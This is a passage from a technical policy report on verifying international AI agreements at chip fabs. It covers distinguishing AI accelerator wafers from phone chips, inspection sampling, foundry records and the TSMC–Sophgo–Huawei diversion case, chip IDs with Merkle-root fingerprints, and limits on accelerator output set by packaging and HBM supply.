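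Memory interfaces usually run along the edges of the die. The H100 die has interfaces for six stacks of HBM, each 1,024 bits wide, or 6,144 bits in total. The A17 Pro's memory interface is 64 bits wide. Apple's M3 Max and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which use ordinary memory, fall in between at 512 bits each. Inspectors could not identify AMD's compute dies this way, because AMD puts the HBM interfaces on separate input-output dies.

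The last sign is the spacing of the metal contacts on the finished surface. The contacts are typically 100 micrometers or more apart for ordinary packages and about 40 micrometers apart for the advanced packaging in most accelerators. Inspectors can easily see the difference with an optical microscope. However, foundries often add the contacts in a separate building, so inspectors in the main fab may never see them.

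The table summarizes these signs. The times are rough estimates for one wafer already under the instrument. None of the checks destroys the wafer.

| Sign | When inspectors can see it | Instrument and time | False alarms | Accelerators that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask identity | Before the first exposure | Barcode reader; seconds | Dies sold in several classes, such as the one in the RTX 4070 and L4 | Any whose masks carry a false label |
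| Die size and dies per wafer | After the first few layers | Camera; under a minute | Gaming cards, large PC and server processors, network switches | AMD's MI300X |
| Arithmetic blocks | After the transistors, until thick wiring covers them | Optical or electron microscope; minutes | Gaming cards | Dies that also serve as PC processors |
| Memory interfaces | From the transistor layers onward | Optical microscope; minutes | Server processors and network chips with HBM | Nvidia's L4, Groq's processor, AMD's compute dies |
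| Fine contacts | After the last wiring layer | Optical microscope; minutes | Apple's M3 Ultra, AMD's Ryzen processors with stacked cache | Nvidia's L4, Groq's processor |

The arithmetic blocks are the best single sign of an accelerator. A designer can build one without HBM, a large die or fine contacts, but it still needs a great many multipliers. Die size is more useful for deciding which wafers to inspect first.

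### Taking a finished chip apart

Inspectors have fewer ways to see the blocks after the last wiring layer is added. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared camera could photograph the blocks from the back of the wafer. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that infrared imaging has limited resolution and that detailed X-ray imaging has so far required a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared images are sharp enough to find large blocks, but the method will probably fail on A16, which has power wiring on the back.

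Alternatively, inspectors could strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. This destroys the chip and, as Dorschel and colleagues point out, takes expensive equipment and many hours of work. They studied images of four chips made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometers, looking for hardware Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip. In every process they found pairs of basic circuits that perform different functions but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. Such pairs are a serious problem when searching for one altered circuit but matter much less when classifying a chip, because an inspector has to recognize an array of thousands of multipliers and can do so despite misreading a few gates.

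The time needed to photograph a die depends mostly on the level of detail. Photographing one layer of an 800-square-millimeter die at 5 nanometers per pixel takes 32 trillion pixels, which would take 3.7 days with a microscope that records 100 million pixels a second. At 500 nanometers per pixel, which is enough to show large blocks, the same microscope would need 32 seconds.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several ways to save time on the detailed version. Inspectors could strip many copies of the same chip, each to a different layer, and photograph them all at once. They could also process several samples of each layer together, use microscopes with many electron beams, or scan only the parts of the chip that matter. The example above would take about 74 days with 20 layers and one microscope. Using 20 copies and 20 microscopes would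 cut that to less than four days, plus the time to strip the layers. The paper warns that the extra equipment and destroyed chips would be expensive.

Inspectors can also use detailed images to test a designer's performance claims. Baker and colleagues suggest using a scan to work out how many operations a chip can perform per clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed separately. Each of the H100's 144 blocks can do 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 gigahertz, the clock speed used for Nvidia's published figure, the whole die could reach a total processing performance (TPP) of about 17,300. Nvidia's figure is lower, at 15,830, because the company sells the H100 with only 132 blocks switched on. The scan would give the same result for a die that Nvidia later turned into an H20, so inspectors couldn't use it to determine the finished product's performance.

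*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorized designs. Experts could take apart a few chips of each design once, assign the design a product class and store a reference image. Inspectors on the line would then only need to check that a wafer matched the image, instead of repeating this work for every lot. If each of the 45 customers at TSMC's Fab 18 had several designs, a library of these images would cover only a few hundred designs. It would need constant updates, because designers often revise a few masks to fix errors, but inspectors would ask the fab to explain any wafer that matched nothing in the library.

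### Evasion through chip design

A designer can divide an accelerator into dies small enough to pass for phone chips. AMD does this to lose less silicon to each defect, so inspectors could not treat small dies as a sign of cheating. They would have to measure the share of each die that does matrix arithmetic, which would take minutes with a microscope, compared with seconds to measure die size with a camera.

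Small compute dies also need fast links to neighboring dies. An agreement could count every die with such links as an accelerator die until packaging records showed otherwise. That rule would catch designs like AMD's, but it would also initially misclassify dies for ordinary products such as Intel's Arrow Lake PC processors, which combine several dies in one package.

A fab could also hide accelerator dies by putting several designs on one wafer. This works only for small dies, because a full-size accelerator die nearly fills the scanner's exposure area of 858 square millimeters. By area, seven dies of 115 square millimeters fit into one exposure. If six were phone processors and one was a compute die like those in the MI300X, each wafer would hold about 80 compute dies, enough for 10 accelerators before accounting for defects. An inspector who examined one die at random would miss the compute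 dies six times out of seven.

Examining every die in one exposure solves most of this problem, because a mask prints the same group of dies each time. In the example, this would take seven times as long as examining one die. A more careful cheat could change masks partway across the wafer, so that only some exposures contained accelerators. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a foundry uses a separate mask to put a malicious circuit into only part of a batch, so destructive tests on a few chips can miss it. To catch this, inspectors could compare all the exposures on a wafer at low resolution. Fabs already compare neighboring dies to find defects, so the main difficulty would be giving inspectors an instrument they trusted.

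Dual-purpose designs are the hardest to classify, because even a perfect image of a chip doesn't show how its owner will use it. Nvidia's RTX 4070 gaming card and L4 data-center accelerator use the same die, and Apple runs some of its AI services on servers built around its own Mac processors. A country could also give a PC processor much larger matrix units than any PC needs. Inspectors could respond by setting a limit on arithmetic capacity per die and tracking every die above it through packaging to its final use. This would burden legitimate PC and gaming companies, and a country could still collect large numbers of chips just under the limit.

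### How many lots to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every wafer to detect large-scale cheating. If a fraction $f$ of the lots declared as phone chips really hold accelerators, the number of random lots needed for a probability $p$ of finding at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

Baker uses a version of this formula, adapted from work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine in data centers. The formula applies equally well to lots of wafers in a fab.

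The 437,000 phone wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected on N3 in 2026 would make 17,480 lots of 25. If 5 percent of those lots held accelerators, inspectors would need to check 59 lots to have about a 95 percent chance of finding one that did. At 1 percent, they would need to check about 299. They would need almost the same number of checks at a fab with twice as many lots and the same share of accelerators.

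The result depends on two assumptions. The first is random access, meaning inspectors choose from all the lots and the fab can't steer them away from any. The second is reliable recognition, meaning inspectors always recognize an accelerator wafer when they see one. The table shows what happens when either assumption partly fails.

| Conditions | Lots to check if 5 percent hold accelerators | Lots to check if 1 percent hold accelerators |
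|---|---|---|
| Random access and perfect recognition | 59 | 299 |
| Inspectors recognize four accelerator lots in five | 74 | 373 |
| The fab swaps in a phone lot half the times an accelerator lot is chosen | 119 | 598 |

Inspectors can tolerate occasional mistakes, but systematic ones are much worse. All wafers of one design look alike, so inspectors who judge by die size will miss an accelerator with phone-sized dies in every lot, no matter how many lots they sample. The one-time examination of each design therefore matters more than the number of lots checked.

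The agreement could make access random by setting an inspection point that every lot passes once, after its transistor layers are built. A device controlled by the inspectors would select about 0.34 percent of arriving lots for the 59-lot sample, or 1.7 percent for the 299-lot sample, without advance notice to the fab. Inspectors would then pick one wafer at random from each selected lot. This also works if the fab scatters accelerator wafers among phone wafers in the same lots, because each wafer chosen still has the same chance of being an accelerator wafer. A lot that never passed the inspection point would escape selection, so inspectors would also need the wafer counts and searches for hidden machines that Baker describes.

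The number of checks needed also depends on how soon inspectors must catch a violation. If they spread 59 checks over a year and 5 percent of lots are in violation, they would catch the first one after 20 checks on average, or about four months. A wafer spends three months in production, so the first accelerator wafers would have left the fab by then. Checking 59 lots every quarter, or 236 a year, would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching a violation within those three months.

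Random sampling is poor at finding small diversions. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one accelerator lot among 17,480, inspectors would have to check 16,606 of them. At the earlier estimate of 6 to 26 Rubin GPUs per wafer, the lot could yield 150 to 650 GPUs, which have far more computing power than the 16-H100 threshold for monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft. Random checks in the fab could support a limit on annual production, but they could not enforce that threshold.

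If the microscope wrongly flagged 2 percent of phone lots, 299 checks a year would produce about six false alarms, and inspectors could settle each one by taking a wafer apart. Even destroying one wafer from each of the 299 lots would cost about $6 million at $20,000 per wafer, compared with $8.7 billion for the whole year's phone wafers.

### How verification studies rate fab inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs its highest feasibility rating and estimates that they would take less than a year to put in place. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees to check that a fab had its claimed capacity and made nothing unauthorized.

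A "High" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and describe their assumptions as "very optimistic". They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which they call quick estimates. The rating also covers inspection as a whole, most of which (counting machines, installing cameras, auditing stock) doesn't involve telling one wafer from another. The rating is therefore a reasonable judgment of whether inspectors could work in a fab, but weak evidence that they could measure the accelerator share.

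*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to be technically sufficient today, because so few companies make advanced chips, HBM and EUV scanners. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

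Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors already know which chips to track. Their analysis covers AI accelerators but not consumer GPUs and CPUs, and it doesn't discuss how to separate the two groups on a shared line. Halting accelerator production on a mixed line wouldn't remove that problem unless phone chip production stopped too. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that diverting enough chips becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls, and random sampling is worst at finding small diversions.

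*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists fab monitoring among 28 mechanisms that could help verify limits on AI research, and proposes it for agreements that also restrict research on better AI chips. The paper notes that independent teardowns of finished chips could reveal their performance, and that only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips. Both points support examining each design once. Teardowns can check a ban on better chips more easily than a production limit, because one forbidden chip proves a violation, while checking a limit requires a count.

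Wasil and colleagues list hidden manufacturing capacity as the way to evade fab inspections and don't discuss accelerators disguised as other chips. None of these studies reports a trial in a working fab. A foundry could run one without a treaty by mixing known phone and accelerator wafers, including some with small compute dies, and measuring how many an outside team sorted correctly and how long it took.

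### Access, disruption and trade secrets

Inspectors would have little reason to walk around the production area, where people shed particles that can ruin chips. The overhead rail could deliver a selected carrier to an inspection station, where a robot would place one wafer under a microscope and then put it back. Inspecting 299 lots a year would mean handling about six a week.

The delay to each lot would be small compared with its three months in the fab. Inspection should happen at a step where wafers can safely wait, because some steps must follow one another within hours, before exposed surfaces react with air or moisture.

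A full inventory would be far more disruptive. According to sources that Baker cites, the yearly inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days and usually involves a shutdown. Shutting down a complex that makes 160,000 N3 wafers a month for one week would reduce output by about 37,000 wafers, worth nearly $750 million at $20,000 each. Permanent inspectors could work without stopping the line. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

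Short notice is easier to accept when inspectors are already on site. Nuclear inspectors traditionally gave 24 hours' notice, and Baker notes that countries with newer agreements accept two hours or less. In 24 hours, a fab couldn't erase the pattern on a wafer, but it could move suspicious wafer carriers out of the inspectors' reach.

How much inspectors learned about trade secrets would depend on the instrument. A photograph of the grid reveals die sizes. A picture of the blocks shows how a designer has arranged the chip. Competitors can usually learn this by taking apart the finished product, but an inspector would see it months before the product went on sale. High-resolution images made midway through production are more sensitive, because they can show temporary structures that the fab later removes and that no teardown would reveal. The settings on the machines are probably the most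 valuable information. Baker warns that inspecting chipmaking machines could raise stronger information-security concerns than inspecting chips, and could be harder and more disruptive.

The station could limit what inspectors see by keeping the images inside a sealed computer and reporting only whether the wafer matched its declared class. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for checking AI software, in which inspectors receive as little as a single yes or no. The foundry would want proof that the computer stored nothing, and inspectors would want proof that the foundry hadn't rigged it to report a match. Inspectors could test it with wafers whose contents they already knew. A yes or no would give them little information for investigating a wrong result, so an agreement would need a rule for when they could see the image itself.

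Wasil and colleagues also suggest limiting access to protect trade secrets, though they warn that countries may still find inspections invasive. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would each carry out their own verification, so Chinese inspectors could work inside TSMC's fabs and American inspectors inside SMIC's. Taiwan protects its most advanced chipmaking processes under national security law, and US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so both governments would have to make exceptions for inspectors. China would also have reason to hesitate, since American inspectors could learn about the yields and methods of SMIC, a company the US is trying to hold back.

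Baker and colleagues note that governments may trust third-party inspectors more, but that a third party could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power. Few people outside the leading chipmakers know enough to recognize an unfamiliar N3 design, and many of those who do have worked for TSMC, its customers or its competitors.

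## What a foundry's records show and how to check them

With so few qualified people to examine wafers, inspectors would probably rely on the foundry's records for most lots and use the microscope mainly to test those records. Foundries already keep detailed records, since mixing up two customers' lots would be an expensive mistake. But a fab doesn't need to know a chip's product class to make it, so the agreement would have to require that label. Inspectors would then compare it with entries the fab needs for production.

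### From customer order to shipping papers

Six kinds of record connect a wafer to a product. Outsiders often hold a matching copy, which makes a false entry harder to sustain.

| Record | What it contains | Who else may hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer order | Buyer, part number, node, number of wafers, delivery address | Chip designer |
| Design file | The shapes to print on each layer, including the outline of the die | Chip designer |
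| Mask set number | The plates made from that design file | Mask supplier, if the foundry uses one |
| Manufacturing execution system | Every step for each lot, with the time, tool, recipe and mask | None, but each tool keeps its own log |
| Test results | A map of working and failed dies on each wafer | Chip designer or an outside test company |
| Shipping papers | Number of wafers, recipient, declared value | Carrier, customs, packaging company |

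The manufacturing execution system is the software that runs the production line. It assigns each lot its next step, sends the recipe to the tool and records the result, including any scrapped wafers.

Suppose a fab accepts an order for 25 wafers of a part called K7 and gives the lot the number 4471. The fab declares K7 as a 100-square-millimeter phone processor, but the part is an 800-square-millimeter accelerator die. The order looks normal. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the price doesn't reveal the false label either.

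The first mismatch is in the design file, where the die outline is eight times too large for a phone processor. The execution system records which masks the scanners load for lot 4471, and the mask numbers trace back to that file. One wafer breaks, leaving 24. The test results cover about 1,560 die positions, but 24 wafers of phone processors would have about 15,360. Finally, the shipping papers may show the wafers going to a plant that mounts dies beside HBM, which phone processors don't use.

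If the fab entered false mask numbers in the execution system, the scanners would load the wrong masks and ruin the lot. But the fab could give inspectors an altered copy of the system's records. To prevent this, inspectors would need to read the live system directly and compare it with the tools' logs and the records of outside companies.

They should also check in both directions, as financial auditors do when they count stock. Each wafer has an identifier laser-marked near its edge, so they can pick a wafer and ask for its record, which would expose production that the fab never entered. To find invented entries, such as phone wafers that the fab never made, they can pick a record and ask to see the wafer.

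Records can be consistent and still mislabel a chip. An accelerator with phone-sized dies, like AMD's MI300X, would produce a test map that looks normal for a phone chip. A customer's false statement could also appear in all six records without causing a conflict, because the foundry would copy it from one to the next.

### How dies made by TSMC reached Huawei

TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, after US sanctions. In 2023 and 2024 it made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain. According to the August 2026 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. TrendForce reported that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report on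 its own investigation.

The teardown company TechInsights found a TSMC die when it took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading accelerator. It told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department about two weeks before the news broke in late October 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* adds that TSMC reported the matter after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor. Both accounts could be true. If TSMC did recognize the order, its records were good enough for someone to find the problem once they knew what to look for.

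TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) describes the government's response. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at 7 nanometers or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei and issued the foundry due diligence rule.

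The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be about $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. SemiAnalysis and Notebookcheck describe a $1 billion fine as fact, but the committee still called it a potential penalty in its August 2026 letter.

Published estimates of how many of these dies TSMC made differ by almost a million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reported the same figure that March. In April, Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, estimated nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues later estimated more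 than 2.9 million.

The value of the wafers doesn't establish how many good dies they held. At an assumed $10,000 each, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips. With about 80 dies of this size per wafer, they would hold 4 million dies. A yield of 50 percent would leave 2 million good dies and a yield of 73 percent would leave 2.9 million, and both yields are plausible. The $500 million figure is also less well established than its repetition suggests, because the committee's letter cites SemiAnalysis for it.

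The gap matters because Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two of these dies. An extra 900,000 dies would be enough for 450,000 accelerators, or about eight months of 910C production at the 2025 rate Patel and colleagues estimate. TSMC could presumably narrow the range quickly, since it must know how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo.

A year after the first discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the dies were the same as in the 2024 teardown and that it had since halted production and sales of those chips.

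### What TSMC could have known

TSMC's internal records for these wafers may well have been consistent, with Sophgo's orders matching its design files, masks and shipments. If the committee's account is right, the false claim was that the chips were Sophgo's own products, and no one can check that from what happens inside a fab.

TSMC could see a good deal about the design, though. Epoch AI puts each die at about 665 square millimeters, which is more than six times the size of a typical phone processor. Sophgo's chip also closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made an AI design like this for any company headquartered in China. His criticism is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on TSMC having known of Huawei's involvement.

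US guidance from October 2023, which flagged products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, may have been less useful than it seems. Nvidia's A100, made on a similar 7-nanometer process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. At the same density, a 665-square-millimeter die would have about 44 billion, just under the limit. For the same die, the area formula in the 2025 rule would give about 60 billion, twice that rule's basic limit.

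The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons in that rule why a foundry might fail to recognize a controlled chip even when it packages and tests the chip itself. Contracts "could prohibit" the foundry from analyzing confidential material such as a design file, and performance can be hard to assess from the file anyway. Not all contracts necessarily contain such a ban, and those that do must still let the foundry process the file to make masks, so they restrict only its use for other purposes.

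The technical difficulty is more fundamental, because a design file isn't enough to calculate a chip's performance. The file lists the shapes on each layer but not what they do. Software can reconstruct circuits from the shapes and count the multipliers, but neither the file nor a scan of the die shows the clock speed or how many blocks the designer will switch on. A die that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 1.8 gigahertz has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,400. At 1.3 gigahertz, its TPP would be about 4,620, below the 4,800 threshold.

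Sorting dies into broad classes needs much less precision. A 665-square-millimeter die full of multipliers is not a phone processor, whatever its clock speed. An agreement could therefore require contracts to permit a narrow analysis of each file, limited to die area and the share of it that does matrix arithmetic. The foundry would not have to predict the finished product's performance.

In its 2024 annual report, quoted in Jackson's *TSMC* (2025), TSMC says its role "inherently limits our visibility" into the use and users of final products. According to Jackson, TSMC also says it cannot identify a chip's designer from the design information it receives. Evertiq's *No foolproof method to keep AI chips away from China, TSMC warns* quotes TSMC's warning that, despite its best efforts, it cannot guarantee that regulators will find it compliant.

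TSMC published this statement while under investigation and had an interest in describing its knowledge as limited. The statement is convincing about end use, since a customer can resell a chip or put it in another product. It is less convincing about product class, because much of the relevant evidence is in the layout.

TSMC did review some designs. Until November 2026, it could check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs to determine whether they fell outside US controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The new US rule ended these checks for the affected customers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes the change as barring fabs from assuming a design's performance based on the customer's specifications, which suggests that the earlier checks may have depended partly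 on what customers told TSMC.

According to The Straits Times, TSMC's new guidance calls for closer checks on customers' operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries. They would help against shell companies, but ownership records might not have exposed Sophgo, whose known affiliate was Bitmain. They also provide little information about what is on the wafer.

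### Chip IDs and a public fingerprint

An electronic chip ID (ECID) could connect a finished chip to the foundry's records long after delivery. Naci Cankaya explains how in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. During wafer testing, a machine blows tiny fuses in the die to record the ID, which typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require exposing the die and rebuilding its circuits with an ion beam.

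If an inspector in a data center found an accelerator with an ID from lot 4471, which the fab had declared as phone processors, the fab would have to explain the discrepancy. The lot number would also date the die, so IDs from the 910C samples could be used to check TSMC's statement that it had made no more of them. Reading the IDs requires access to the test pins, which some designers lock before selling a chip. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC keeps a complete archive of IDs, but cites no confirmation from the company.

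An archive is useful evidence only if nobody can change it without being detected. Cankaya cites the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025 for allegedly stealing TSMC's 2-nanometer secrets, and argues that insiders who can copy secrets might also alter production records. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, called a Merkle root, each time it adds a batch of chips, while keeping the records themselves private.

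A Merkle root is a single number computed from a set of records. A hash function turns each record into a number of fixed length, and changing one character of the record gives a completely different number. The function then combines these numbers in pairs until only the root is left. The example below uses invented three-digit numbers for four chips. Cankaya's proposal concerns chip IDs, and the example adds a product class to each record.

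| Chip | Identifier | Recorded class | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot 5102, wafer 1, die 10 | Accelerator | 412 |
| 2 | Lot 5102, wafer 1, die 11 | Accelerator | 87 |
| 3 | Lot 5102, wafer 2, die 10 | Accelerator | 655 |
| 4 | Lot 5103, wafer 1, die 200 | Phone | 230 |

To combine two numbers, the example multiplies the first by 3, adds the second and keeps the last three digits:

$$3 \times 412 + 87 = 1323 \rightarrow 323$$

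$$3 \times 655 + 230 = 2195 \rightarrow 195$$

$$3 \times 323 + 195 = 1164 \rightarrow 164$$

The foundry publishes 164. A year later, someone changes chip 3's class to "phone", and its fingerprint becomes 118. The second pair now gives 584, and the root becomes 553. Anyone who compares the new root with the published number can see that the records have changed. This toy rule would be easy to cheat, because many different records could produce 164. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a false record that gives the same root is practically impossible.

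The foundry can also prove that one chip was in the original records without revealing the others. For chip 3, it would show an inspector that chip's record, the fingerprint 230 and the intermediate number 323, from which the inspector could recalculate 164. With 3 million chips in the records, the proof for one chip would need only 22 such numbers. Each record should include a secret random value, because lot numbers and die positions are predictable enough for an outsider to guess a record and test the guess against its fingerprint.

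The root cannot show that the first entry was true. If the foundry had falsely recorded chip 3 as a phone chip from the start, it would have published 553 on the first day, and every later check would have matched. A chip that the foundry never entered would not affect the root, but if an inspector later found that chip in a data center, the foundry could not prove that the chip was in the records.

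Cankaya considers false original records a contrived threat, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and pressure TSMC without outsiders noticing. This argument is reasonable for an archive of past production but much weaker for chips made under a future limit, when a government would have a motive to falsify the first entry. The Sophgo case also suggests that nobody needs to pressure the foundry if a customer can give it false information. A published root would have preserved TSMC's records of the Sophgo wafers without revealing that the wafers were going to Huawei.

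Cankaya's proposal would keep the size of each batch secret, but inspectors need totals, so an agreement would also need to change that part. It could use a variant called a Merkle sum tree, in which each combined number also carries a running count. The foundry could then give inspectors the numbers of accelerator dies, other data-center dies, and phone or PC dies under the root to compare with its quarterly declaration. The counts would be fixed in advance, but they would be only as accurate as the labels they are based on.

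### Checking records without revealing products

These records reveal customers' product plans. An agreement could protect those plans with coded names, restricted access or a third party that holds the designs. Governments and companies have tried parts of each approach, though not for a treaty on AI chips.

Coded names are the simplest way to conceal customers' identities. A declaration could list "Customer 14, design 3" with its die size, product class and number of wafers. The foundry would keep the key and reveal the customer and design behind any entry inspectors selected. Wafer volumes alone could still identify a customer, as with the lettered customers in TSMC's annual report, so even the coded version should go only to inspectors.

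The foundry should also fix the key in advance by including it in the published fingerprint. Otherwise it could wait to see which entry inspectors chose and then assign a harmless design to that code.

Inspectors with restricted access would see real names and files, but only on the foundry's premises. Nuclear safeguards agreements have long let a country ask international inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on site, without taking a copy away. Cankaya likewise suggests that TSMC could disclose chip records to cleared inspectors when needed. A chip inspector might look up the selected lots on a computer with no outside connection and leave with only a list of matches and discrepancies. It is harder to protect against what inspectors remember, particularly if they later work for a competitor.

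Foundries already give some records to one government, in the quarterly reports on authorized chip designers that ArentFox Schiff describes. So foundries can produce such data regularly, but a company may be much less willing to let a rival government see it.

The third approach would place design files with an organization that both sides trust. When a designer sent a file to the foundry, it would also send a copy to this holder, and the foundry and the holder would compare hashes to confirm that their copies matched. The holder would measure the die and its arithmetic blocks, assign a class and tell inspectors only the result. Inspectors could then check wafers against a reference image from the same file. Software companies commonly leave source code with an escrow agent, who releases it under agreed conditions, but the agent usually doesn't have to judge what the code does. A holder of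 leading-edge designs would need rare expertise and very strong security, since one break-in could expose every major company's unreleased chips.

Outside packaging and test companies have already acted as third-party checkers, although they certified chips and did not hold design files for inspectors. Some Chinese designers obtained advanced chips without a license after an independent packaging or test company confirmed that US controls did not cover them, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean article relaying the Financial Times. The US sharply restricted this route in November 2026. The certifying companies depended on chip designers for business, which gave them an incentive to decide in the designers' favor. A treaty would do better to pay the holder of the design files from a common fund and let both sides test the holder with designs whose class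 they already knew.

The restriction also affects consumer phone chips. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US to license them but warned that waiting for licenses could seriously disrupt production.

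## What testing, packaging and memory reveal about each die

After a wafer leaves the fab, inspectors can compare the foundry's labels with physical evidence, because each die still has to be tested, packaged and connected to memory. Accelerators also stand out more at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic but over 90 percent of its HBM and CoWoS capacity. CoWoS, the TSMC process that packages most high-end accelerators, mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. Epoch AI's methodology gives a slightly lower CoWoS share of 87 percent, but on either figure an inspector would have seen mostly AI hardware on those packaging lines.

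### An accelerator and a phone chip after the fab

The table follows Nvidia's H100 and Apple's A17 Pro through the steps after the fab.

| Step | Nvidia H100 | Apple A17 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | About 63 dies per wafer, each with 144 nearly identical processor blocks | About 610 dies per wafer, each with a mixture of processor cores, graphics, camera circuits and a neural engine |
| Sorting | Dies pass with 132 working blocks | Apple has used dies with one faulty graphics core in a tablet |
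| Packaging | On an interposer beside five working HBM stacks, 80 gigabytes in total | Under 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory |
| Final test | Up to 700 watts; memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second | A few watts; memory delivers about 51 gigabytes a second |

Most wafer tests reveal little about a die's purpose. The tester sends patterns of ones and zeros through the circuits and checks what comes out. Software generates these patterns to find broken transistors, and they look much the same for any chip. Functional tests reveal more because they make the die do its job, such as multiplying matrices or processing a camera image. But the designer writes them, and a dishonest designer could leave some functions untested.

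Inspectors could run their own test on a finished chip by timing how long it takes to multiply two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns each, which requires about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 would need 9 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit rate. The A17 Pro's neural engine would need about 250 milliseconds, even with simpler 8-bit numbers. The chip might be faster than the test shows, because software could limit its speed during the test and someone could remove that limit later.

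The final test is the first that can separate an H100 from an H20. It would not settle cases such as the L4 accelerator and its gaming counterpart, the RTX 4070, which have their memory on the circuit board, outside the package. Inspectors would have to follow those chips to the companies that build the boards.

This evidence arrives late. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia GPU spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final testing. These steps follow three months in the fab, so inspectors would see the finished product five to six months after the wafer start.

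### Three ceilings on production

An accelerator with HBM needs compute dies, memory stacks and space on a packaging line. Inspectors can calculate how many accelerators each supply allows, and the lowest figure is the limit:

$$A \le y \times \min\left(\frac{D}{k},\; \frac{H}{h},\; C \times p\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of good compute dies and $k$ is the number in each accelerator. $H$ is the number of good HBM stacks and $h$ is the number in each accelerator. $C$ is the number of CoWoS wafers, $p$ is the number of packages that fit on one, and $y$ is the share of packages that work. A company that reported more accelerators than the limit would have an undeclared source of compute dies, HBM stacks or packaging.

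Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, is a useful example because its memory was late. *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, an article on an investor site, reports that the investment bank KeyBanc cut its 2026 forecast from 2 million Rubin GPUs to 1.5 million because of delays with HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Suppose TSMC had already made enough good dies for 2 million GPUs, but memory companies delivered only enough HBM for 1.5 million.

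KeyBanc also expected Nvidia to get 650,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 for all its products. The example assumes 200,000 of them go to Rubin. Two dies of 814 square millimeters and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters cover about 2,600 square millimeters. Input-output dies and gaps might bring the total to 3,000, which would allow about 11 packages per wafer. The example uses a yield of 98 percent, which TSMC's CoWoS lines have passed, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

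| Supply | Amount | Needed per GPU | Working GPUs it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good compute dies | 4 million | 2 | 1.96 million |
| HBM stacks | 12 million | 8 | 1.47 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 200,000 | 1/11 | 2.16 million |

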